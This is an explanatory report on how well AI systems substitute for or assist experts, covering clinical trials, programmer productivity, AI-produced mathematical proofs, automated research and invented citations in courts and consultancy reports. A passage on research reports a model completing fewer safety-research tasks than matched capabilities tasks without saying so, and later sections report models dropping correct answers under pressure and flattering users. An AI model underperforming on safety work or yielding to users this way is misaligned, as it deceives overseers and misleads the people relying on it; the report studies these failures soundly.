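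A reviewer who reads only the notes cannot know what the health worker failed to ask or observe. The model also works only from the notes, so its suggestions can make a plan fit the notes better without making it fit the patient better. Those suggestions were about as likely to move testing and prescribing away from the doctor's choices as towards them. The health workers adopted roughly a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at picking the good ones, much like the British participants.

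The Nigerian result means that better notes are weak evidence of better care unless somebody has also examined the patient. The Kenyan officers' improvement may still be real, because the settings and tools differed.

### Consultants and programmers

The best-known trial outside medicine, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting. One set of 18 tasks involved inventing and marketing a new product, which GPT-4 did well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks than those without AI, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher.

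The researchers designed another task to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes that could mislead them if not combined carefully. The right answer was given by 84.5% of those without AI, about 70% of those with GPT-4, and about 60% of those with GPT-4 and the training. Current models can do much that GPT-4 could not, but relying on them is still risky when users cannot tell whether a task is beyond the model. The training did not solve that problem.

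Programmers can also misjudge how much a model helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%.

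This is good evidence that people can't reliably judge their own productivity with AI, and a reason to distrust surveys that ask them to. But the tools have improved so much since then that it is poor evidence about programming today. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Programmers who returned from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but the uncertainty range for each estimate included a slowdown.

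METR considers even these results unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the others. If the programmer withholds the first five, the study will show no benefit. Programmers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long each task took.

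In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR concluded that newer models probably speed up experienced programmers, but that this kind of randomised trial could no longer measure by how much. Such trials work only while people are willing to be assigned to either group, so they may become hardest to run for the tools people find most useful.

### When a person makes the model better or worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Human-AI teams usually did better than people alone. But on average they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

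The outcome depended strongly on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one experiment, people working alone classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI alone 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Teams also did relatively better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, though only about a tenth of the results were for creative tasks. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI, so the averages may not apply to language models, but Goh's diagnosis trial fits the pattern.

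A small calculation shows how a person can lower a stronger model's accuracy. Suppose a model diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly, and a doctor working alone would diagnose 75. The doctor reviews the model's answers and corrects half of its ten errors, which saves five patients from a wrong diagnosis. But the doctor also replaces 20% of its 90 right answers with wrong ones, which adds 18 errors. The team gets

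90 + 5 − 18 = 77

patients right. That is slightly better than the doctor alone and much worse than the model, even though the doctor caught half of the model's mistakes.

In general, let m be the model's accuracy, r the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Then

team accuracy = m + (1 − m)r − mw

The team is more accurate than the model only if (1 − m)r is greater than mw. As the model improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly change. For a reviewer who corrects half of the model's errors, the table shows the largest share of right answers they can change before the team becomes less accurate than the model alone.

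| Model's accuracy | Highest share of right answers the reviewer can spoil |
|---|---|
| 60% | 33% |
| 75% | 17% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 97% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

For a very accurate model, this arithmetic favours autonomous medical AI, which an article in *JAMA* has argued for. But it counts every error equally. If each of the doctor's 18 wrongful overrulings caused one unit of harm and each of the five corrections prevented ten, the review would prevent 50 units of harm and cause 18. The hospital would be right to keep the doctor, despite the fall in accuracy from 90% to 77%.

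Over-reliance is the opposite mistake. If a reviewer accepts every suggestion, the team is exactly as accurate as the model. This helps when the model is better than the person and hurts when it is worse, as it was on the consultants' brand task. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which inexperienced readers of mammograms were right 79.7% of the time when they received a correct suggestion, but 19.8% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

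Training in AI does not necessarily prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. All of them could consult GPT-4o's advice on six cases, but for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged 73.3% and the others 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole effect came from the three cases with faulty advice, the doctors lost about 28 points on each. A real model that gave bad advice less often would do less damage on average, but doctors might also be less alert to its errors.

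Telling doctors to trust the model more would lead them to overrule fewer of its correct answers but accept more of its wrong ones, and telling them to trust it less would do the reverse. To improve on the model, they need a way to tell which of its answers are correct.

One way is for the model to flag doubtful answers. Suppose the doctor in the example reviews only the 20 answers in which the model is least confident, and these include eight of its ten errors. With the same habits as before, the doctor corrects four errors and changes 2.4 of the 12 right answers to wrong ones, on average. The team gets 91.6 patients right instead of 77. The doctor is no more skilled than before, so all of the improvement comes from the choice of which answers to review.

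Oversight can also work when the reviewer has evidence to check the answer against. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical model from Google. Clinically significant hallucinations appeared in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, but the cardiologists usually caught them and made fewer errors overall with the model than without it. In one case, AMIE's response described an abnormality on a heart scan that the scan's report did not mention. A cardiologist could discover this by reading the report, which takes much less time and skill than diagnosing the patient again.

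## AI results in mathematics and science

Mathematics has produced the strongest case so far for replacing experts with models. Between May and November 2026, models settled several problems that specialists had worked on for decades. A computer can confirm every step of a proof, which is a stricter check than a cardiologist has when comparing a model's answer with a scan report.

### What models proved in 2026

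On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten grid with unit spacing has 100 points and 180 such pairs. Erdős knew that an adjusted grid does better, but its number of pairs still grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model found a family of arrangements that exceeds this limit for some fixed ε, however large n becomes.

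People had supplied the problem and many of the tools. Nine mathematicians who checked the proof, including Alon and Bloom, trace its crucial ideas to earlier work in other areas, though they say the connection may be clear only in retrospect. They also shortened the argument and extended it somewhat. One of the nine, Daniel Litt, called the result the first produced autonomously by an AI that was exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026).

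The next result concerned one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, equivalent to a century of work by one agent.

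How much people contributed to that proof is in dispute. According to Quanta Magazine, the mathematicians Hou and Luo used computer simulations in 2013 to find a situation in which a related set of equations might blow up. More recently, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI has denied all such allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the approach as well as the question. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger, heavily AI-assisted result that needs no outside force.

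On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot. The conjecture concerns problems whose best answer is hard to find, such as dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A known method always gets at least about 87.8% of the best possible number of links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing slightly more is NP-hard, which means a fast method for doing so would also give fast solutions to a huge range of other problems that experts believe have none.

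A computer checked this proof in Lean, the language for machine-checkable proofs, but people found it hard to read. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. Moshkovitz found that the proof introduces a completely new code, a mathematical device at the centre of such proofs, but that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. It is also hard to establish how much people contributed. The proof cites a lot of earlier human work, but OpenAI disclosed its prompts for only ten of the proofs it released, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

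The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, fell in stages. It says that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the points where it equals zero, lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers below x can differ from a standard estimate. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI's October release then ruled out zeros in the outer parts of the region where they could lie, which limits the error in the estimate to roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis lowers this limit to roughly x^(1/2). For primes below 10^16, ignoring smaller factors, the limit falls from 10^14 to 10^8.

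Alpöge released a full proof on 20 November, after working on it with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the collaboration. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that already worked together in a simpler setting, and found the right counterpart of that setting for the real problem. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge, with dozens of surprising steps. This is closer to a human-AI team than to a model working alone, although Claude seems to have done most of the final stage.

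The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper to explain it. Volunteers still checked it within about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the four steps they followed.

1. They confirmed that the hypothesis itself was stated correctly. The statement was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
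2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools compared what the code proves with the statement in Mathlib, and found them identical.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the file. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

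The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original could not interfere with them. One of them checked the entire file in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By contrast, mathematicians are still working through an unfinished 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and first shared months earlier, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026).

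### Why mathematics suits models

A model that fails on almost every attempt can still do valuable mathematics. If each attempt at a proof has an independent 1% chance of being right, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one correct proof (1 − 0.99^100), and 500 attempts have a chance of over 99%. But somebody then has to tell any correct proofs from the wrong ones, which may look just as convincing.

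Suppose a model attempts 1,000 proofs, ten of which are correct, and a checker accepts all ten. The table shows how the value of the accepted proofs depends on how often the checker also accepts an incorrect one.

| Share of wrong proofs the checker accepts | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 91% |
| 1% | 10 | 50% |
| 5% | 50 | 17% |
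| 20% | 198 | 5% |

If few of the submitted proofs are correct, a reviewer who catches 95% of wrong proofs could still be wrong about five out of six of the proofs they accept. A sound proof checker accepts no wrong proofs, so it belongs in the top row of the table. In mathematics, a developer can therefore turn a low success rate into a reliable product by paying for more attempts, which is not possible in most other kinds of research.

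Systems that automatically check a model's proposals were producing new results before the famous proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve proposes solutions that a computer can score. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months, so the advantage was in covering so many areas at once. Another system, in which language models proposed proof strategies and Lean checked each step, solved nine open Erdős problems, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026).

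OpenAI's October release gives a rough idea of the failure rate and the cost. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372, or 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of those as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems attempted. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, the total comes to about $1,100 to $11,000 per released result. That is cheap for a problem that specialists had failed to solve, unless someone has to pay specialists to read the failures. The largest results cost far more. OpenAI did not use the standard three-hour procedure for its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, and Navier–Stokes took thousands of agents.

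Only 42% of the released results came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, although Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics. Human readers still have to check the results without a Lean proof, so those results belong lower in the table.

Lean also does not check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. If somebody left out "that differ by two" in the Lean version, Lean would accept an easy proof that there are infinitely many pairs of primes, which the ancient Greeks knew. Leech and colleagues reported that four days after the October release, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. A specialist can sometimes do this check quickly, though.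 The formal statement of OpenAI's partial Riemann result is nine lines long, while the paper that proves it has 199 pages.

### The Erdős claim that OpenAI staff withdrew

In October 2025, seven months before the unit distance result, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this a misrepresentation. The site marked a problem as "open" if Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in papers that were already published. Weil deleted the post.

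Weil's claim went beyond the evidence, which showed only that GPT-5 was good at searching the literature. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's staff took "open" to mean that nobody had solved the problem. GPT-5's search was still useful because it found papers that the list's maintainer had missed. Old solutions can be hard to find, since they may be in obscure journals or use different terms from the question.

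Lean would not have prevented the mistake, because a proof checker tests whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new. The solutions GPT-5 found could all have been correct, and Lean would have accepted them. To find out whether they were new, OpenAI needed to ask people who knew the literature, and one email to Bloom would probably have been enough.

In May 2026, OpenAI asked nine outside mathematicians, including Bloom, to check its proof of the unit distance result. It published the result together with their assessment, a paper by Alon and colleagues. Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI Just Solved a Problem That Stumped Mathematicians for 80 Years* notes that several of the people who verified the proof had publicly criticised the company's earlier claims. Their confirmation carries more weight because critics have less reason than supporters to overlook a flaw.

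Disclosure has remained uneven. In October 2026, OpenAI said how many problems its model had attempted and kept a public record of corrections, so outsiders can work out a success rate. However, for all except ten of the proofs, it published neither the prompts nor a summary of the model's attempts. Outsiders can confirm that many of these proofs are correct but can't tell how much help the model had in finding them.

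### Research without a quick check

Williams says the skills needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI research is a useful test of this, because models can run the experiments on a computer but no proof checker can confirm the conclusions.

In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, one of the first systems meant to do research from start to finish. It proposed ideas, wrote and ran the code, and produced a paper. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) reports an independent test in which five of the system's 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. The papers typically cited only five sources, and some contained invented numbers or unfilled placeholders. The system also judged well-known techniques to be new, the same kind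 of error that OpenAI's staff made about the Erdős problems. Each paper cost only about $6 to $15, but the low price is of little use if an expert has to check which numbers are real.

Sakana's second version did better. In 2025, the company submitted three papers the system had written to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One scored highly enough to be accepted, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. Sakana judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepts a much smaller share of papers than workshops do. Reviewers rarely rerun a paper's experiments, so their approval is fairly good evidence that a system can write a plausible paper, but weaker evidence that its findings are true.

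Both versions had to do everything, so a poor paper could have come from a bad idea or from bad code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) evaluates the ideas separately. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so a newer model could not score higher just by being a better programmer. For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 5.5 with the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, so an investigation that cost the best expert $2,300 in computing would cost the model about $1,000. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

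The result is strong evidence that models can do more than carry out experiments that people have designed. Choosing the next experiment is a large part of what researchers mean by "taste", and the comparison with the best expert on each task was demanding. But each task came with a question already chosen and a way to score the answer. Outside a test, a researcher also has to notice when a measurement has gone wrong. GPT-6 Astra failed to do this in Epoch's pilot experiment, where it mistook its own setup error for a finding.

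A model's failure may also be harder to spot than a coding error. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. According to OpenAI, the model's output did not mention that its work on the safety tasks was worse.

### Reading and citing the literature

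Researchers also spend much of their time reading other people's work and deciding how far to trust it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares four models with seven specialists, three per paper, on 24 papers about whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. The specialists and models filled in a long questionnaire that covered, for example, whether the sample was large enough and whether the results met the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer.

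The researchers first measured how well the three specialists agreed with each other, then added a model as a fourth rater. If agreement did not fall significantly, they counted the model as performing like an expert. GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano passed. Google's Gemini models did about as well on most tasks but too often judged that a paper met the criteria for identifying a cause of cancer.

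This test is lenient because half of the new score is still agreement between people. Three specialists form three pairs, and adding a model creates three more. If the specialists matched each other 70% of the time and a model matched them only 50% of the time, the group's score would fall by 10 points, to 60%, although the real difference is 20 points. The specialists' answers were also an uncertain standard. At least two of the three agreed on 92% of the multiple-choice questions, but with three options, that would happen 78% of the time if they answered at random. Their agreement was 0.34 on a standard measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

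The models' answers were mostly close to the specialists', and hallucinations were rare. The models struggled most persistently to judge a study's methods and to find contradictions within a paper. The researchers could not compare the models' error rate on these tasks with the specialists', so it is unclear whether people would have done better. A review team could reasonably have a model extract dates, sample sizes and stated results, but it would want a specialist to examine the methods of any paper its conclusion depended on.

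Specialists can miss some of a model's errors, even in answers about their own work. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had scientists question a model about their papers. The researchers drew up a list of 20 kinds of error from 68 questions and answers. Ten more scientists then judged answers about their own work. Without the list, they readily noticed wrong or incomplete answers. The list seemed to help them find subtler problems they had overlooked, particularly small hallucinations and faulty citations.

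One answer in the study described how engineers tested an array of 185 microphones before using it. The details were accurate, so the answer could have passed a check of each sentence against the source. But it left out the main test, which had led to most of the improvements to the array. The model's developer noticed only that something was missing, while the expert also saw that the order of events was wrong.

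Summaries can also mislead by dropping the limits on a finding. "The drug reduced pain in 60 adults over six weeks" might become "the drug reduces pain". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain such broad claims, and asking a model to avoid inaccuracies made these claims more common. Most of the newer models in the study also did worse than older ones. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the difference between models and people may not hold for current models, but the prompt result is a reason not to assume that an instruction to be accurate will help.

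Invented references are much easier to check, yet they have reached published research. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported on its scan of 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. It said it had confirmed at least 100 invented citations in 51 papers, or about 1% of those scanned. The invented citations were a far smaller share of all the papers' references. An earlier GPTZero scan of 300 papers submitted to ICLR found more than 50 invented citations. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but anyone can verify them by looking for the cited works.

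An invented reference does not make a paper's results wrong, but it shows that the authors did not read the source they cited and that several reviewers failed to notice. Software could have searched for every title in minutes, but the authors relied on the model without checking, as have some lawyers who cited invented cases.

### What has passed to models

Models now do most of the searching for proofs of precisely stated mathematical problems. In December 2026, an employer with such a problem would have good reason to try a model before hiring a specialist. Software also increasingly writes and checks the formal version, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the right one. In AI research, models now write most of the code at leading laboratories, and *TasteVal* suggests that they can choose experiments better than experts when the question and the measure of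 success are fixed.

AI has been slower to explain proofs than to produce them. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must give people insight and understanding, which they say the AI proofs have not done. Their definition does not make the Riemann hypothesis any less certain, and mathematicians can now build on it as an established fact. But if a mathematician's job includes explaining why something is true, a 17-million-line file leaves most of the explaining still to do.

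The gap may not last. In October, human experts worked through OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis within two weeks of its release, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Models can also help with this work. When Moshkovitz could not find two key claims in the Unique Games paper, OpenAI's Astra assembled them from passages scattered through it.

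People still choose most of the questions. Mathematicians had posed the problems that OpenAI gave its model, often decades earlier, and had agreed on what would count as an answer. A biologist asking whether a virus causes cancer has no such agreement. Somebody has to decide which studies to trust, what evidence would be enough and when to pay for a new experiment, and a wrong judgement may take years of further research to discover.

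## Errors recorded in courts, consultancies and newsrooms

Invented references have also reached judges and governments in documents that professionals had signed or charged for. These cases were nominally augmentation, because a lawyer or consulting firm remained responsible for the work, but the model had replaced whoever would normally have looked up the source.

### Invented cases in court filings

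The first well-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a federal court in New York. When Avianca asked the judge to dismiss the claim, the plaintiff's lawyers, who had only limited access to a legal research service, used ChatGPT to find cases for their reply. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that they cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with made-up quotations. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

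On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers in *Mata* and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He imposed the penalty partly because he found that they had acted in bad faith by defending the fake cases instead of promptly correcting the record. Six weeks earlier, in a similar case, an Australian court had dismissed an appeal by a man who represented himself and had cited fictitious cases, possibly with a chatbot's help.

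In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was only alleged. The database held 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 by 23 November 2026, about eleven times as many.

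The total is still growing, but new decisions seem to be arriving more slowly. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, but some of it will probably disappear because cases often enter the database late. Subtracting the 2026 figures from 2,334 leaves 944 decisions from earlier years, yet Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) put the whole database at 719 in January. Charlotin must therefore have added about 225 older decisions since then. If late additions raise the third-quarter count similarly, it could end up close to the first-quarter count.

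Most of the filers are not lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October 2026, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, though it includes suspected cases. A lawyer who files a fake case could have checked it but didn't. Someone without a lawyer is using the model in place of an expert, and may not know that a citation needs checking or how to check it.

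Vaquill found that American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. Courts identified the tool in only 117 of these entries. About half of those involved ChatGPT, but 30 to 40 involved products sold specifically to lawyers, so lawyers who buy a specialist product still need to check its output.

The largest penalties have grown, but the typical penalty has changed little. Among the American lawyer entries that list a sum, the median is $3,000, less than the lawyers in *Mata* paid. The largest is $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These sums can include the other side's legal fees. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. In Canada, a lawyer who had used invented citations had to pay C$31,150 in costs. An expert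 told Law Times that no court or tribunal in the country had ordered a larger sum in such a case, according to *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

Other lawyers have received only a warning. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an American appeal in which the majority reminded a lawyer to take care, over the objection of a judge who wanted sanctions. Only 116 of Vaquill's 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction. How a lawyer responds once the error is discovered also matters. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility.

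### Two Deloitte reports

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to review its system for enforcing the conditions attached to welfare payments. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, contained errors, including a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted journalists to the errors, according to Fortune (2025).

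On 22 August, a journalist asked about four sources cited in Deloitte's report, according to emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). Two were books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, which the report cited on six pages. Crawford confirmed that neither book existed. The third was an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that nobody could find. The fourth, an article by Terry Carney, was real, but Deloitte had given it the wrong title and used it to support a point about modular system design, when it was about automation and the conditions imposed on people who receive benefits.

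The errors came from work that probably seemed clerical. In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte said its team had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool, built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations". A model can invent a plausible title to complete a citation. Everyone on the team had taken training that stressed checking output against the sources. The letter, dated 2 September, said that staff had reviewed the output but missed some of the errors. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that the team had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

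The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code, but not for this. It complained that Deloitte had first described the errors as badly transcribed references, without mentioning AI, and demanded the return of the final payment of A$97,587.11. A department spokesperson told CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000, about 22% of the original contract. Deloitte also corrected the citations and the summary of the court case, disclosed its use of AI on the code, and said its findings and recommendations had not changed.

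A similar case came to light in Canada that November. Deloitte had written a 526-page health staffing plan for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, at a cost of nearly C$1.6 million. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to papers that did not exist or that nobody could find. The reporter, Justin Brake, had contacted some of the supposed authors, including Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor whose team the plan cited for the claim that incentives to keep staff save money. MacLeod replied that the team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for one.

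Deloitte Canada said it had used AI to support "a small number of research citations" and would correct them, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. Deloitte did not say whether it would refund any money. Brake (2026) later reported in *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI* that a watchdog had no power to investigate and that Deloitte had helped draft the government's response to the original story.

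Deloitte's defence that the findings stood is more convincing for the Australian review than for the Canadian plan. Much of the Australian review examined computer code, and that work did not depend on a law book. In the Canadian plan, the missing papers were cited as evidence for claims about what would save money. Those claims may still be true, but readers no longer have the stated reason to believe them.

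### News and climate questions

Courts and consultancies mostly find errors by accident, but broadcasters have searched for them deliberately. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The answers, in 14 languages, came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists assessed their accuracy, sourcing and context, and whether they distinguished opinion from fact.

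| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problem, such as a missing or misleading attribution | 31% |
| Major inaccuracy, such as an invented detail or outdated information | 20% |

One outdated answer named Francis as the current Pope after he had died. The 45% can include true answers that credit the wrong newspaper, so the 20% is closer to the share of answers that were false. Results also varied widely between assistants. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

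In an earlier, smaller BBC test, published in February 2025, 51% of the answers had significant problems. The BBC's results in the larger audit were somewhat better. Both tests used models much weaker than those of December 2026, and the broadcasters compete with AI assistants for an audience. But their journalists were well placed to notice when an answer misreported a story, since they often knew the original.

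An audit that asks each question once will miss answers that change when the user objects. In November 2026, a UNESCO-backed study reported that 15 models abandoned correct answers about climate under pressure. If a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, then abandons a fifth of those correct answers when users insist they are wrong, its accuracy falls from 95% to 76%.

Models also tend to side with users on personal matters. *Flatter Me*, from the newsletter misaligned bits, quotes a 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues. In the study, 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal conduct. This is a serious weakness in a substitute for an expert, because clients pay lawyers and doctors partly to tell them things they would rather not hear. A lawyer who dropped a correct reading of the law whenever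 a client objected would be little use.

### Have newer models reduced these failures?

The failures fall into five types: inventing a source, misreading a real one, leaving something out, yielding to the user and failing to check. The evidence of improvement is strongest for invention. Leading models make fewer false statements on tests of factual recall than they did a year ago, and many can now search for a case instead of relying on memory. The falling quarterly figures in Charlotin's database also suggest improvement, though weakly. But invention has not stopped. Lee knew of two or three British cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now, but the list reached 100 in October 2026.

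In court filings, misstatements of real cases may be replacing invented cases. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. These errors are harder to find because the case exists, so someone has to read it. They are also easy to correct badly. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who admitted using AI without verifying the citations, then filed a "corrected" brief that removed the quotation marks around the invented passages but kept the false descriptions of the cases. There is no good measurement of whether newer models misread sources less often, but in the comparison of scientific summaries described earlier, most of the newer models exaggerated findings more than older ones did.

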